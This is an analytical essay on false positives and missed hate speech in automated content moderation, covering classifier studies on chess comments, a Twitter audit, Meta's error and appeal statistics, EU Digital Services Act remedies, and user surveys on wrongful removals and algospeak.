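Harmless words can cause many more wrong flags in a community with its own vocabulary. On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content while he presented a podcast about the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. It restored the channel within 24 hours. Radić suspected that talk of black against white had caused the block, but YouTube gave no specific reason, and the cause remains unknown.

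Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether hate speech classifiers wrongly flag comments about chess. They ran two classifiers on 681,995 comments from 8,818 videos on five chess channels. Davidson and colleagues had trained one on tweets, and the other was a BERT model trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh then read 100 randomly chosen flagged comments from each classifier.

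| Result | Classifier trained on tweets | Classifier trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 1.25% (about 8,500) | 0.43% (about 2,900) |
| Hateful, of 100 flags read | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless, of 100 flags read | 87 | 82 |
| Unclear, of 100 flags read | 8 | 3 |

They also read 1,000 comments that at least one of the classifiers had flagged, and found 82.4% harmless, 11.9% hateful and 5.7% unclear. The abstract describes a published set of 1,000 harmless comments, but this sample contained only 824.

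Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh use "false positive rate" for the share of flags that were wrong, which is roughly one minus precision. The share of harmless comments that were flagged was much smaller, about 1.1% for the classifier trained on tweets and 0.35% for the one trained on Stormfront. On its own data, the tweet classifier had wrongly flagged nearly 5% of non-hateful tweets, and its precision for hate speech was 44%. It wrongly flagged harmless chess comments about a quarter as often, but its precision there was only about 5% because so few of the comments were hateful.

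The flagged comments included "White's attack on Black is brutal" and another that praised a beautiful attacking sequence and thanked the host. The researchers suggest that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" may have triggered the classifiers. This is very plausible, but they inferred it from reading the comments and did not test it by replacing the words and running the classifiers again. The BERT model reads words in context and still made these mistakes. A white supremacist forum presumably contains few examples of "black" as the name of a side in a game.

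The study does not show what happened to Radić's channel. YouTube may use quite different classifiers, and it blocked a video, while the study tested comments. The study does show that an operator can estimate precision to within about five percentage points by reading 400 randomly chosen flagged posts. Estimating recall takes much more reading, because the missed posts are among the unflagged ones, and at a base rate of 0.29% a random sample of 10,000 posts contains only about 29 hateful ones. Nobody read the unflagged chess comments, so the two classifiers' recall is unknown.

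### Hate that stays online

Platforms also make the opposite error and leave hate speech up. The 2026 audit checked which tweets were still online in February 2023, five months after they were posted. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random samples for the eight languages, 80% were still online, including 48 of the 60 violent ones. In German, 62 of the 74 hateful tweets were still online.

Twitter removed only some of the 20% that had disappeared. Fewer than half of these cases were due to account suspensions. In the others the tweet itself was gone, and the researchers could not tell whether Twitter or the author had deleted it. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than others, while scams were about 29 percentage points more likely and adult content 17 points more likely. However, the researchers collected the tweets about ten minutes after posting, so they missed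 any faster removals. Elon Musk also bought the company in late October 2022, partway through the five months, but leaving out accounts he had reinstated did not change the results.

These figures don't show how many harmless tweets Twitter removed as hate speech, because Twitter did not give the reason for each removal. A platform can miss hateful posts while also removing harmless ones. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, researchers ran more than 107,000 comments from four datasets through the automatic moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. On some datasets, the tool let through up to 94% of the hateful messages, but it removed all of them once the researchers added slurs. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words for purposes such as teaching.

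Those are the worst results and come from selected comments, so they are not rates for ordinary chat. But the tool makes both errors because it treats slurs as the sign of hate. Reducing both requires better evidence about each post, from a better classifier or a person who reads it.

### Ranking tweets for people to review

The 2026 audit argues that people should make the decisions and that the classifier should only choose what they read. The classifiers could not separate hateful tweets from the rest, but half of the hateful tweets were among the top 3.2% of scores. In the example of a million tweets, moderators who read the 32,000 highest-ranked would find about 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones, compared with about 93 if they read 32,000 at random.

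With the broader definition, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. In English alone, 10% is 5.1 million tweets a day. If moderators read only 1%, they would catch between 20% and 40% of hateful tweets in most languages.

The audit's answer is to rank by popularity as well, since a tweet that nobody sees does little harm. Two thirds of the hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11% of them received 80% of the total. The researchers simulated a queue with this ranking:

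priority = hate score × log(1 + number of early interactions)

If three moderators read each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour each, preventing 80% of the interactions with hateful tweets in all eight languages would require about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. It would cost 1.3% of revenue for English alone and about $21 million a year for German. The researchers compare these costs with the maximum fines, which are 10% of revenue in Britain and were €50 million under Germany's Network Enforcement Act. They conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

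The simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet and never remove a harmless one, since it doesn't count wrongful removals. Of the 32,000 tweets, about 30,500 are harmless. If moderators wrongly removed 1% of these, they would remove about 300 harmless tweets along with the 1,450 hateful ones. At 5%, they would remove about 1,500 harmless tweets, more than the number of hateful ones they find. Three moderators who each make mistakes 5% of the time and decide by majority would remove only about 220 harmless tweets if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because the same borderline tweets confuse everyone, and agreement among the trained annotators in this study was only 0.50.

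The queue also needs a tweet's first ten minutes of interactions to rank it, and the simulation then counts those same interactions as prevented, although moderators could not have stopped them. These interactions stand in for later ones, which is reasonable if early popularity predicts later popularity. The researchers acknowledge that prompt review would require faster procedures.

The formula also gives a priority of zero to any tweet without early interactions, however hateful it is, so a threat that only its target reads would go to the bottom of the queue. Harmless posts by little-known people would rarely come up for review, but a popular harmless post with misleading words would come up early.

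Ranking by popularity does not help equally in every language either. In German, preventing 80% of the interactions would cost $20.7 million, while reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets would cost $13.6 million, although the researchers present the first goal as easier. The German estimates are uncertain, with a range of $8 million to $30 million for the first, so the difference may be due to chance.

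The comparison with fines is weaker than the rest of the argument. As the researchers note, platforms do not expect to pay the legal maximum. They also found that Twitter removed no more hate in German than in languages without a comparable law, and they suggest that the German fines may have been more for faulty reporting procedures than for failures to remove posts.

Even so, ranking tweets for human review is easier to justify than deleting them automatically. When only a few percent of flags are correct, deleting every flagged tweet would mostly remove harmless ones, whereas a moderator can see at a glance that a tweet is about a chess game or a diet. But human review takes many people, and Meta, for one, is handing more of its review to AI.

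Some newer models might reduce the number of posts people must read. Mazzoni and Failla tested two, Jev and Laya, that take a written policy and return a choice with a confidence value instead of text. An operator could accept decisions above a confidence of 0.8 and send the rest to moderators. Jev's confidence was useful for this in several tests, but it did not consistently match how often the model was right. Laya's was less useful for identifying errors. About 30% of the posts in one test set, taken from Bluesky, were unsafe. That category is broader than hate speech, but the share is roughly a hundred times the 0.29% in the Twitter sample, so an operator would have to check the accepted decisions on its own posts before relying on them.

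## Platform records: removals, appeals and reversed decisions

Researchers can run a public classifier on ordinary posts to see what it flags, but they cannot do this with the systems inside Facebook or YouTube. Evidence on those systems comes from the companies' own reports, appeals and cases that reach the press. These records mostly concern wrongful removals, meaning restrictions on posts that did not break the platform's rules. They often do not show whether a classifier or a person made the mistake.

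### Plymouth Hoe

Plymouth Hoe is a public green above the sea in Plymouth, England. "Hoe" is an old English word for a ridge of land, but also a slang insult for a woman. In January 2021, British news outlets reported that Facebook was removing posts that named the place. Facebook apologised, said it had removed the posts by mistake and promised to investigate. In its apology, it did not say whether a classifier, a list of banned words or a reviewer was responsible.

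Six months later, the Associated Press reported that Facebook had flagged comments in a gardening group in western New York, including one that recommended a "push pull hoe", a weeding tool. Any exception Facebook may have made for the place name evidently did not cover the tool.

Unlike *Diät*, which means "diet" and is no evidence of hate, "hoe" is an insult in one of its senses, so a classifier should give it some weight. The mistake is to ignore the rest of the post. A classifier that weighs word pairs could learn that "Plymouth Hoe" is harmless, but it would have to learn "garden hoe" separately. Models that use context probably make this mistake less often. Facebook never said how many posts it had removed, and the problem became known because local people complained and journalists wrote about it.

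### Meta's count of its own mistakes

In late 2024 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, wrote that the company's error rates were too high and that it too often took down harmless posts, according to The National News Desk's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly*. In January 2025 his successor, Joel Kaplan, blamed such errors on automatic scanning for every kind of violation. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 had been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. It decided to scan automatically only for illegal content and severe violations, and to act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. It also loosened its rules on hate speech, which it now calls hateful conduct.

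Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States within one quarter. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it reported that the reduction had reached more than 75%.

A company can reduce wrongful removals by removing fewer posts, without judging posts any better. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram removed 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If 15% of removals were wrong in both years, wrongful removals would still have fallen by 54%, from 1.11 million to 510,000. Fewer users would have lost harmless posts, but the drop would not be evidence that the classifiers had improved.

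The precision of the removals is the better measure here, and Meta first published a worldwide figure for it in December 2025. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. The December 2024 estimate corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%, so if Meta measured both the same way, the improvement is real but much smaller than 75%.

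Meta calculates the figure by sampling removed items and having people label them again. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label an item, with a third to settle disagreements, and the measure covers most but not all enforcement. Samples can also miss short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

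Meta also reports its mistakes as a share of all posts, less than one in a thousand. Users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so even a small share can be a large number; one in a thousand of 200 billion, for example, is 200 million.

The larger problem is that the 91% precision figure is an average over all of Meta's rules. On Facebook in the EU, hateful conduct accounted for only 3.9% of the posts and comments removed in the first half of 2025, and spam for 46%. If the worldwide mix were similar, overall precision could be 91% even if precision for hateful conduct were 50%, as long as the other removals averaged 92.7%. The hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has charts of items removed, appealed and restored, but none of precision.

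### AI reviewers and the employees' account

In its March 2026 announcement *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta said it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and rely less on outside moderation firms. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Most of the test results it gave were about scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. The result most relevant to false positives was that the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the results concerned hate speech, where the same words can be an attack or a quotation.

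By June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

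On 25 November 2026 *The Guardian* published a very different account by Meta employees, retold in Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). They said that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that they should have left up. Some of the remaining teams had half or two thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta responded by repeating the 13% figure and pointing out that people can appeal.

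The two accounts do not contradict each other, because the 13% is an average. Suppose that 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes were on English posts and 10% on posts in other languages. If the AI made 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in the other languages, its total would be

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

of the human total, which is 13% fewer. Everyone who writes in another language would be worse off.

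The figure is also modest. If human reviewers are wrong in 10 of every 100 removals, a 13% lower error rate means 8.7 in 100. An AI that also catches 10% more violations removes more posts, so wrongful removals would fall only from 10 to about 9.4. Meta did not say whether "mistakes" means a rate or a count, whether it includes missed violations, or which languages and rules the tests covered. The figure is some evidence that the models do no worse than people on average, but it is not evidence about harmless German posts that contain a suspicious word.

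The employees' account is evidence that such removals happen and that people inside the company consider them a problem, but not of how often they happen. The employees are anonymous, probably notice failures more than the millions of routine decisions, and have an understandable interest in keeping human reviewers. The phrase "severely broken" is the headline writer's, so I would not read much into it.

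The mistakes that Meta admitted during the autumn's elections were of a different kind. In October 2026, for example, it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes. Meta gave two explanations, neither of which involves the meaning of a word. Wallace reports that it first blamed unusually high rates of posting, and a day later blamed a security system that had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles.

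### What European law gives the author

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to send its author a statement of reasons. The statement must give the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule the post allegedly broke, whether the platform used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. The Act does not expressly require the platform to name the word that led to a flag, so the author of a post about a diet might learn only that it counted as hate speech.

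Under Article 20, the author can complain to the platform for free for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone. This rule matters more as platforms automate their reviews. Meta said in March that people would keep a key role in appeals over lost accounts, but in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that users who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. The Act would not allow fully automated appeals in the EU, but it does not say how long the supervising person must look at a post.

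Article 21 lets the author take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The body's decisions are not binding, but the platform must engage with it in good faith. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, asks the platform for the post and judges whether the platform's decision followed its own rules. If the platform does not supply the post within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. The centre's decisions took 65 days on average.

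In a case from Romania, TikTok suspended an account for hate speech, and the user brought a dispute in March 2025. The centre received the post in May, found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore the post and delete the strike, which TikTok did.

### Reversal rates and error rates

The most detailed figures on complaints are in Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025:

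| Facebook's decision | Number | Automated | Complaints | Reversed after a complaint | Reversed, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal for hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% |
| Showing a post to fewer people for hateful conduct | 48,115 | 99.9% | 9,516 | 4,358 | 46% |
| Removal for nudity or sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% |
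| Removal under any rule | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |

Facebook reversed almost half of the disputed decisions to show a post to fewer people, but only one in eight of the disputed removals. Automated systems had made nearly all of the former, so the difference suggests that automated decisions on hate speech are wrong more often, though Meta presumably acts on weaker evidence when it reduces a post's distribution, because it does not treat this as a finding that the post broke a rule.

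The 12% is a reversal rate, the share of complaints that led Facebook to restore the post. An error rate would be the share of all removals that were wrong. Only about one removal in five led to a complaint, and nobody outside Meta knows how many of the others were mistakes. The same 22,804 restored posts fit very different error rates:

| Assumption | Wrongful removals | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
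| Every author of a wrongly removed post complained, and reviewers restored exactly those posts | 22,804 | 2.5% |
| Removals without a complaint were wrong as often as those with one, and reviewers made no mistakes | about 107,000 | 11.6% |
| The same, but reviewers recognised only half of the wrongful removals | about 214,000 | 23.1% |

Reviewers can also restore hateful posts by mistake. If they restored every harmless post and one in 20 of the hateful ones, only about 13,600 of the restored posts would have been harmless. The counts also do not match exactly, because some complaints concern removals from before January. Meta cautions that some restored posts had not been removed by mistake and that some mistaken removals are not reversed.

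Appeals Centre Europe reversed 35 of the 77 hate speech removals (45%) that it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026. This is nearly four times Facebook's own rate, but the two are not comparable because the centre's cases come from several platforms and from people who were motivated enough to go to an outside body, often presumably because their case was strong. The 45% also excludes default rulings, which the centre made when platforms failed to supply the post. These accounted for about two thirds of its decisions on removals of all kinds.

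The centre disagreed even more often when a platform had left a reported post up, reversing 1,006 of 1,433 such decisions on hate speech (70%). Civil society groups brought many of these disputes and chose which cases to submit. The result still fits the audit of Twitter, where most hateful tweets stayed online. A platform that removed fewer posts to reduce wrongful removals would probably raise this reversal rate.

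### The Oversight Board on automation

The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds, reviews a small number of the company's decisions. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations. A 2021 case shows how a wrongful removal can be upheld on appeal. An Indigenous artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells. The belt was about the graves of children at a former residential school in Canada, and its title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", quoted an old slogan of forced assimilation in order to condemn it. Facebook's automated system flagged the post, a reviewer removed it as hate speech, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Meta acknowledged the mistake only after the Board had selected the case. Because the appeal failed, the removal would have looked correct in the company's statistics.

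In 2022, the Oversight Board considered a case in which a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and Facebook's software then removed matching posts. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% succeeded, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. The removals were not for hate speech, but a classifier that wrongly associates a word with hate speech can similarly repeat its mistake wherever the word occurs. The Board recommended that Meta act quickly when an image in the bank has a high rate of successful appeals, and that it publish error rates for wrongly banked content under each rule. In an earlier case about a breast cancer post, the Board had asked Meta to tell users when automation had removed their content and to audit a representative sample of automated removals.

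In 2026 the Board invited public comments on the use of large language models in moderation. CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, replied with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which mainly concerns hate that platforms miss. One of its examples is the juice box emoji, which some users post as a code for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. CyberWell says that models need context to tell such uses from harmless ones, and calls for human oversight. As with *Diät*, harmless uses of the emoji could be flagged if a classifier's training data contained it mostly as a code and rarely in posts about school lunches.

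### Errors by language, topic and word

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy, broken down by official EU language. Meta's indicator is the share of automated decisions that it later reversed. For posts and comments on Facebook in the first half of 2025, the share was 24.7% in Maltese, 23.1% in Italian, 18.5% in German, 10.7% in English and 5.9% in Slovenian. Across Facebook and Instagram together it was 4.1%, lower than in any single language, probably because that figure also covers items such as accounts and adverts.

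Of the other 23 languages, 12 had a lower share than English and 11 had a higher one, so these figures do not simply confirm that moderation is worse outside English. A low share may mean few mistakes, few complaints, or reviewers who rarely reverse automatic decisions. The figures also date from before Meta's switch to large language models in 2026. They combine all rules, so the German 18.5% may have little to do with hate speech.

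Meta does not publish error rates by topic or by word, and no other large platform is known to do so. The European Commission keeps a public database of the reasons platforms give for their moderation decisions, but it does not contain the posts, so nobody can use it to find words that removed posts had in common.

A breakdown by rule and language would take little extra work for a company that already labels samples. Covering ten rules in each of the 24 official languages would take 96,000 posts, using samples of 400, the size suggested earlier for the chess comments. If two people read each post at 100 posts an hour, the pace in the Twitter simulation, the reading would take 1,920 hours in total, or about a year's work for one person. Posts with video would take longer.

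The same kind of reading would give rates by word, starting with words that are unusually common among restored posts. Such a list could have revealed the problem with "hoe" before newspapers reported it, and would show whether a word causes mistakes only in one language or under one rule. Platforms have a reason not to publish the list, because people who want to spread hate could use it to choose words that moderators have learned to leave alone. Platforms could still give it to researchers, and the Digital Services Act already allows approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms to study such risks.

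## Surveys and interviews: what a wrongful removal does to the speaker

A platform records removals and reversals, but not how a removal affected the person who wrote the post. Researchers have to ask people about that. Most of their surveys cover removals under any rule, so hate speech removals are only part of what respondents describe.

### Three groups who report more removals

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), asked 909 Americans in autumn 2020 whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Of these, 29% had lost content and 12% had lost an account. The figures do not represent the whole country, because the researchers deliberately recruited many transgender people, members of ethnic minorities and conservatives.

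Among transgender respondents, 46% had lost content and 19% an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender respondents (people whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth). Among conservatives, 34% had lost content and 21% an account, compared with 25% and 10% of political moderates. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to have lost an account (16% compared with 10%), but the difference for content was not statistically significant.

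Everyone who answered "yes" thought the site had been wrong, so these figures don't measure how many removals were mistakes. Haimson and colleagues therefore analysed a second survey, in which 207 conservative, transgender or Black people who had lost content or an account described in their own words what had happened. Two of the researchers sorted the descriptions and compared them with the sites' rules as far as they could. The table gives the number of people in each group who described each kind of content, and some people belong to two groups.

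| Removed content | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false claims | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Content removed as adult although it followed the rules | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Hate speech | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1 | 4 | 11 |

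Haimson and colleagues conclude that the conservatives' removed posts had usually broken the rules, while those of transgender and Black participants usually followed the rules or fell into a grey area where the right decision is unclear. They do not give a total for each group, and the counts support the conclusion better for some groups than for others. Fourteen transgender participants had lost harmless content as "adult", and only three had lost adult content that broke the rules. Among conservatives, two had lost harmless content this way and ten had lost adult content that broke the rules. The evidence is weaker for Black participants, since as many of them reported losing adult content that broke the rules as reported losing posts about racism.

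The grey area also depends on the researchers' judgement. One transgender participant wrote "Men are trash" about being sexually assaulted. Haimson and colleagues count this as a grey area because men are the more powerful group, but a rule that protects everyone from attacks based on gender would prohibit it. They state that they are politically liberal and put the concerns of oppressed people first, so other researchers might have classified some posts differently. They also classified the removals without seeing the posts. Some cases still leave little room for argument, such as a site's removal of one participant's cat pictures as sexual.

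A person's feeling of being wrongly accused is not evidence that a removal was a mistake. One conservative wrote that he hated LGBT people, and Facebook removed the post as hate speech and banned him for 30 days. He told the researchers that the post was true. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship*, a research review in Tech Policy Press, finds little evidence that platforms single out conservatives. That is compatible with the survey if conservatives lose more posts because they break the rules more often.

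For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, a British survey, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) questioned 627 people who had posted on TikTok, of whom about 13% had had content removed. Disabled respondents reported more removals than others, even after the researchers allowed for how often people posted on controversial topics. Straight men reported removals about as often as women who were not straight, judging by the coefficients of the statistical model, and more often than straight women. But half of the men who had lost content said that it included material some people might find offensive.

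### What the author loses

The accusation can hurt more than the loss of the post. A Black participant in the American survey had written about the murder of George Floyd, and Facebook removed the post as hate speech. Another was discussing anti-racism and received the same label for describing white people negatively. Both were writing about hatred, and the platform accused them of it. Someone who gets the label for a post about a diet is more likely to be baffled than hurt.

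A lost post can also matter because of when its author wrote it. One transgender man announced his transition on Facebook, and the post was gone within an hour. He took this as a reminder that "trans people don't get a place on social media". Losing an account is worse, since the author also loses contacts and old posts. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) describes an appeal made in May 2021, during the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, which asked Arab Facebook users to submit removed posts that had led to restrictions on their accounts. It drew 588 responses in two weeks. A sample of volunteers cannot show how common such removals are, but unlike in most surveys, other people can read the removed posts and judge them.

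*Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) argues that suppression, where a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people, reduces the income of people who earn money from their posts. Suppression is hard to prove, since a video may also get few views because few people like it. In the British survey, 20% of the 45 Black respondents thought TikTok had suppressed their content and 11% had had content removed. Among white respondents, the figures were 12.5% and 12.3%. The survey cannot show whether TikTok suppresses Black users more or Black users have more reason to suspect it. Ungless and colleagues consider it harmful for users to believe they are being suppressed, even if they are mistaken.

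Speakers also have to work to be heard again. One TikTok creator told interviewers that a video mentioning "gay" and "trans" reached an audience only on the eleventh attempt. Haimson and colleagues cite reports of Black activists who keep spare accounts so that a suspension does not cut them off from their community. Appeals also take time and may fail, as one did for the artist who posted the wampum belt.

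### What a stated reason changes

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, contacted Reddit users within hours of a removal to avoid relying on old memories. Volunteers moderate Reddit's thousands of separate communities, often with automatic tools. The researchers' program collected 10,000 recent posts at a time, waited three hours, checked which ones the moderators had removed and wrote to the people who had posted them. About 8% replied, which gave 907 usable answers.

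About 60% of respondents disagreed that the removal of their post was fair, and 24% agreed. In their written comments, 37% said they did not understand why it had happened. People who had spent longer on a post were less likely to find its removal fair and less likely to expect to post in that community again. One autistic woman had put great effort into a request for advice in a disability community, and was sad that nobody would now answer it.

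About 40% of respondents had received a reason for the removal, and they rated the removal roughly one point fairer on a five-point scale (standardised coefficient 0.384), where the average rating was 2.4. The effect on whether they expected to post again was much smaller, about a quarter of a point. A reason helped more if it told the author something new. It made no significant difference whether a person or a program had supplied it.

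Jhaver and colleagues did not run an experiment or check which removals were justified. Moderators may give reasons mainly when a post has clearly broken a rule, which would make those removals seem fairer even without an explanation. Respondents who had read the rules before posting found the removal less fair than those who had not, perhaps because they believed they had complied. A person whose harmless post a classifier has flagged is in the same position. If the platform tells a person on a diet that the post was hate speech, they can't learn anything from the explanation.

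Correct removals can improve what people post. The University of Florida's Warrington College of Business reports a study of about 10,000 Reddit users who broke fewer rules and wrote better-received posts after removals, especially when moderators explained their decisions. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. But a measure based on later posts misses anyone who stopped posting. And if a removal was a mistake, both the author and the onlookers would learn in the same way to avoid a harmless word.

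### Whether a machine decided

Respondents can say how a removal felt and what they did afterwards, but they often do not know who made the decision. In the American survey, 68% of those who had lost content thought the platform itself had removed it, which could mean software or an employee. About 23% thought a volunteer moderator had, and 14% were unsure. Of the Reddit users who received a reason, half thought a bot had sent it and 29% could not tell, but a bot may only have delivered a moderator's decision.

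The British respondents thought a report by another user was the most likely reason for TikTok to remove content that followed its rules. Facebook automates about half of its hateful conduct removals in the EU, so a user there who blames "the algorithm" for one has roughly an even chance of being right. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) point out in *(In)visible moderation* that the invisibility of moderation makes its bias hard to assess.

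Users form their own theories about moderation. In the British survey, non-binary respondents believed more strongly than men that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about social justice, though none of them reported losing such a post. They may have heard about censorship from others or noticed that they rarely saw such posts. Surveys can also miss removals that users don't know about. On Reddit, which does not automatically notify authors, 42% of respondents learned of the removal only from the researchers' message.

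### Words people stop using

A user who believes that a word causes removals may stop writing it, even if the belief is wrong. On TikTok, people write "le$bean" for "lesbian", "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill", a practice known as algospeak. Nineteen creators who used it explained why in interviews in the summer of 2022. One made educational videos about sexual assault and said that TikTok had removed a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". Videos with the word partly disguised stayed up. Another, who often discussed race, respelled "white" even when naming a favourite colour.

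The interviewers chose these people because they already used algospeak, so the interviews cannot show how common it is. The creators were also guessing at the cause of each removal, but they changed their wording even when they guessed wrong. Several said that TikTok eventually began to detect the new spellings, so they had to invent others, use emojis or whisper the word. Viewers then have to learn each new code.

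News organisations also alter words to avoid being flagged. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team puts symbols and numbers into sensitive words but avoids substitute words, because these often make sense only in one language or group.

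Researchers can also study the altered words directly instead of relying on what people remember. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* examines the captions of more than 200,000 film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, most of them run by creators who are also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. State censorship and ordinary moderation overlap on Douyin, so an altered word does not necessarily mean that its author fears a hate speech classifier.

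Avoiding a word could make the classifier's mistake worse. Suppose a word appears equally often in hateful and harmless posts, and half of the people writing harmless posts start to respell it. Hateful posts then make up two thirds of the posts with the normal spelling. A classifier trained on these posts would learn a stronger link between the word and hate, and would be more likely to flag people who still spell it normally. None of these studies tested this, but it follows from how training sets the weights.

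Few people seem to leave a platform over moderation. About 3% of the British respondents had stopped using TikTok, and only one of them gave too much moderation as a reason. But the survey recruited by screening for TikTok users, so it probably missed many who had left.

### Who bears the errors

The same error rate per post can affect two people very differently. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags half of all harmless posts that contain certain words, and two people each write 200 posts a year. One uses those words in two posts about a diet and can expect one flag, while the other uses them in 40 posts about racism and can expect 20. If the platform suspends an account after three flags, the first person cannot reach that limit in a year, but the second almost certainly will.

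Repeated flags could also cause harm unrelated to identity, such as a nutrition coach losing customers, but the coach has little reason to suspect that the platform is biased against dieters. Black and transgender users, by contrast, may well connect a flag with how others treat them elsewhere. Mayworm and colleagues argue that unequal treatment is a harm in itself, beyond the lost posts, because it repeats inequalities that people already face. Some classifiers learned from annotators to treat African American English as offensive, so its speakers may be flagged for much of their everyday vocabulary.

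An isolated error may go unexplained. Members of a group can compare their removals and notice a pattern, and journalists may take an interest. A person with one inexplicable flag has nobody to compare it with and will probably move on, so the mistake stays in the system.

### When hateful posts stay up

Platforms can also drive people away by removing too little. All three groups in the American survey complained that worse posts than theirs had stayed online. One transgender participant was briefly suspended for swearing at a Twitter user they considered transphobic, and was angry that Twitter took no action against the other account. A transgender person of colour said that Facebook found nothing wrong with reported anti-Black comments but quickly removed criticism of white people. The DSA Observatory (2023) treats both refusal to remove and excessive removal as unequal moderation.

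Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2020), in *Drawing from justice theories to support targets of online harassment*, asked 573 Americans what should happen after harassment. Respondents favoured apologies, removing the content and banning the offender, and disliked mediation and changes to the size of the target's audience. Haimson and colleagues cite earlier research in which Black and transgender people were less likely than others to want more exposure after an incident. People who want to be less visible will probably post less, so this is some indirect evidence that harassment silences its targets, though a preference does not show how many posts they decided not to write.

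Wrongful removals and missed hate speech put some of the same people at risk. If a platform raises its threshold so that fewer transgender users lose harmless posts, it will also leave up more posts that attack them. This harm is already considerable, since most hateful tweets in the Twitter audit stayed online. It is also harder to measure than wrongful removal, because users can tell researchers about a removed post, while a post that someone was too frightened to write leaves no record. Posts that people don't write for fear of a flag leave no record either.
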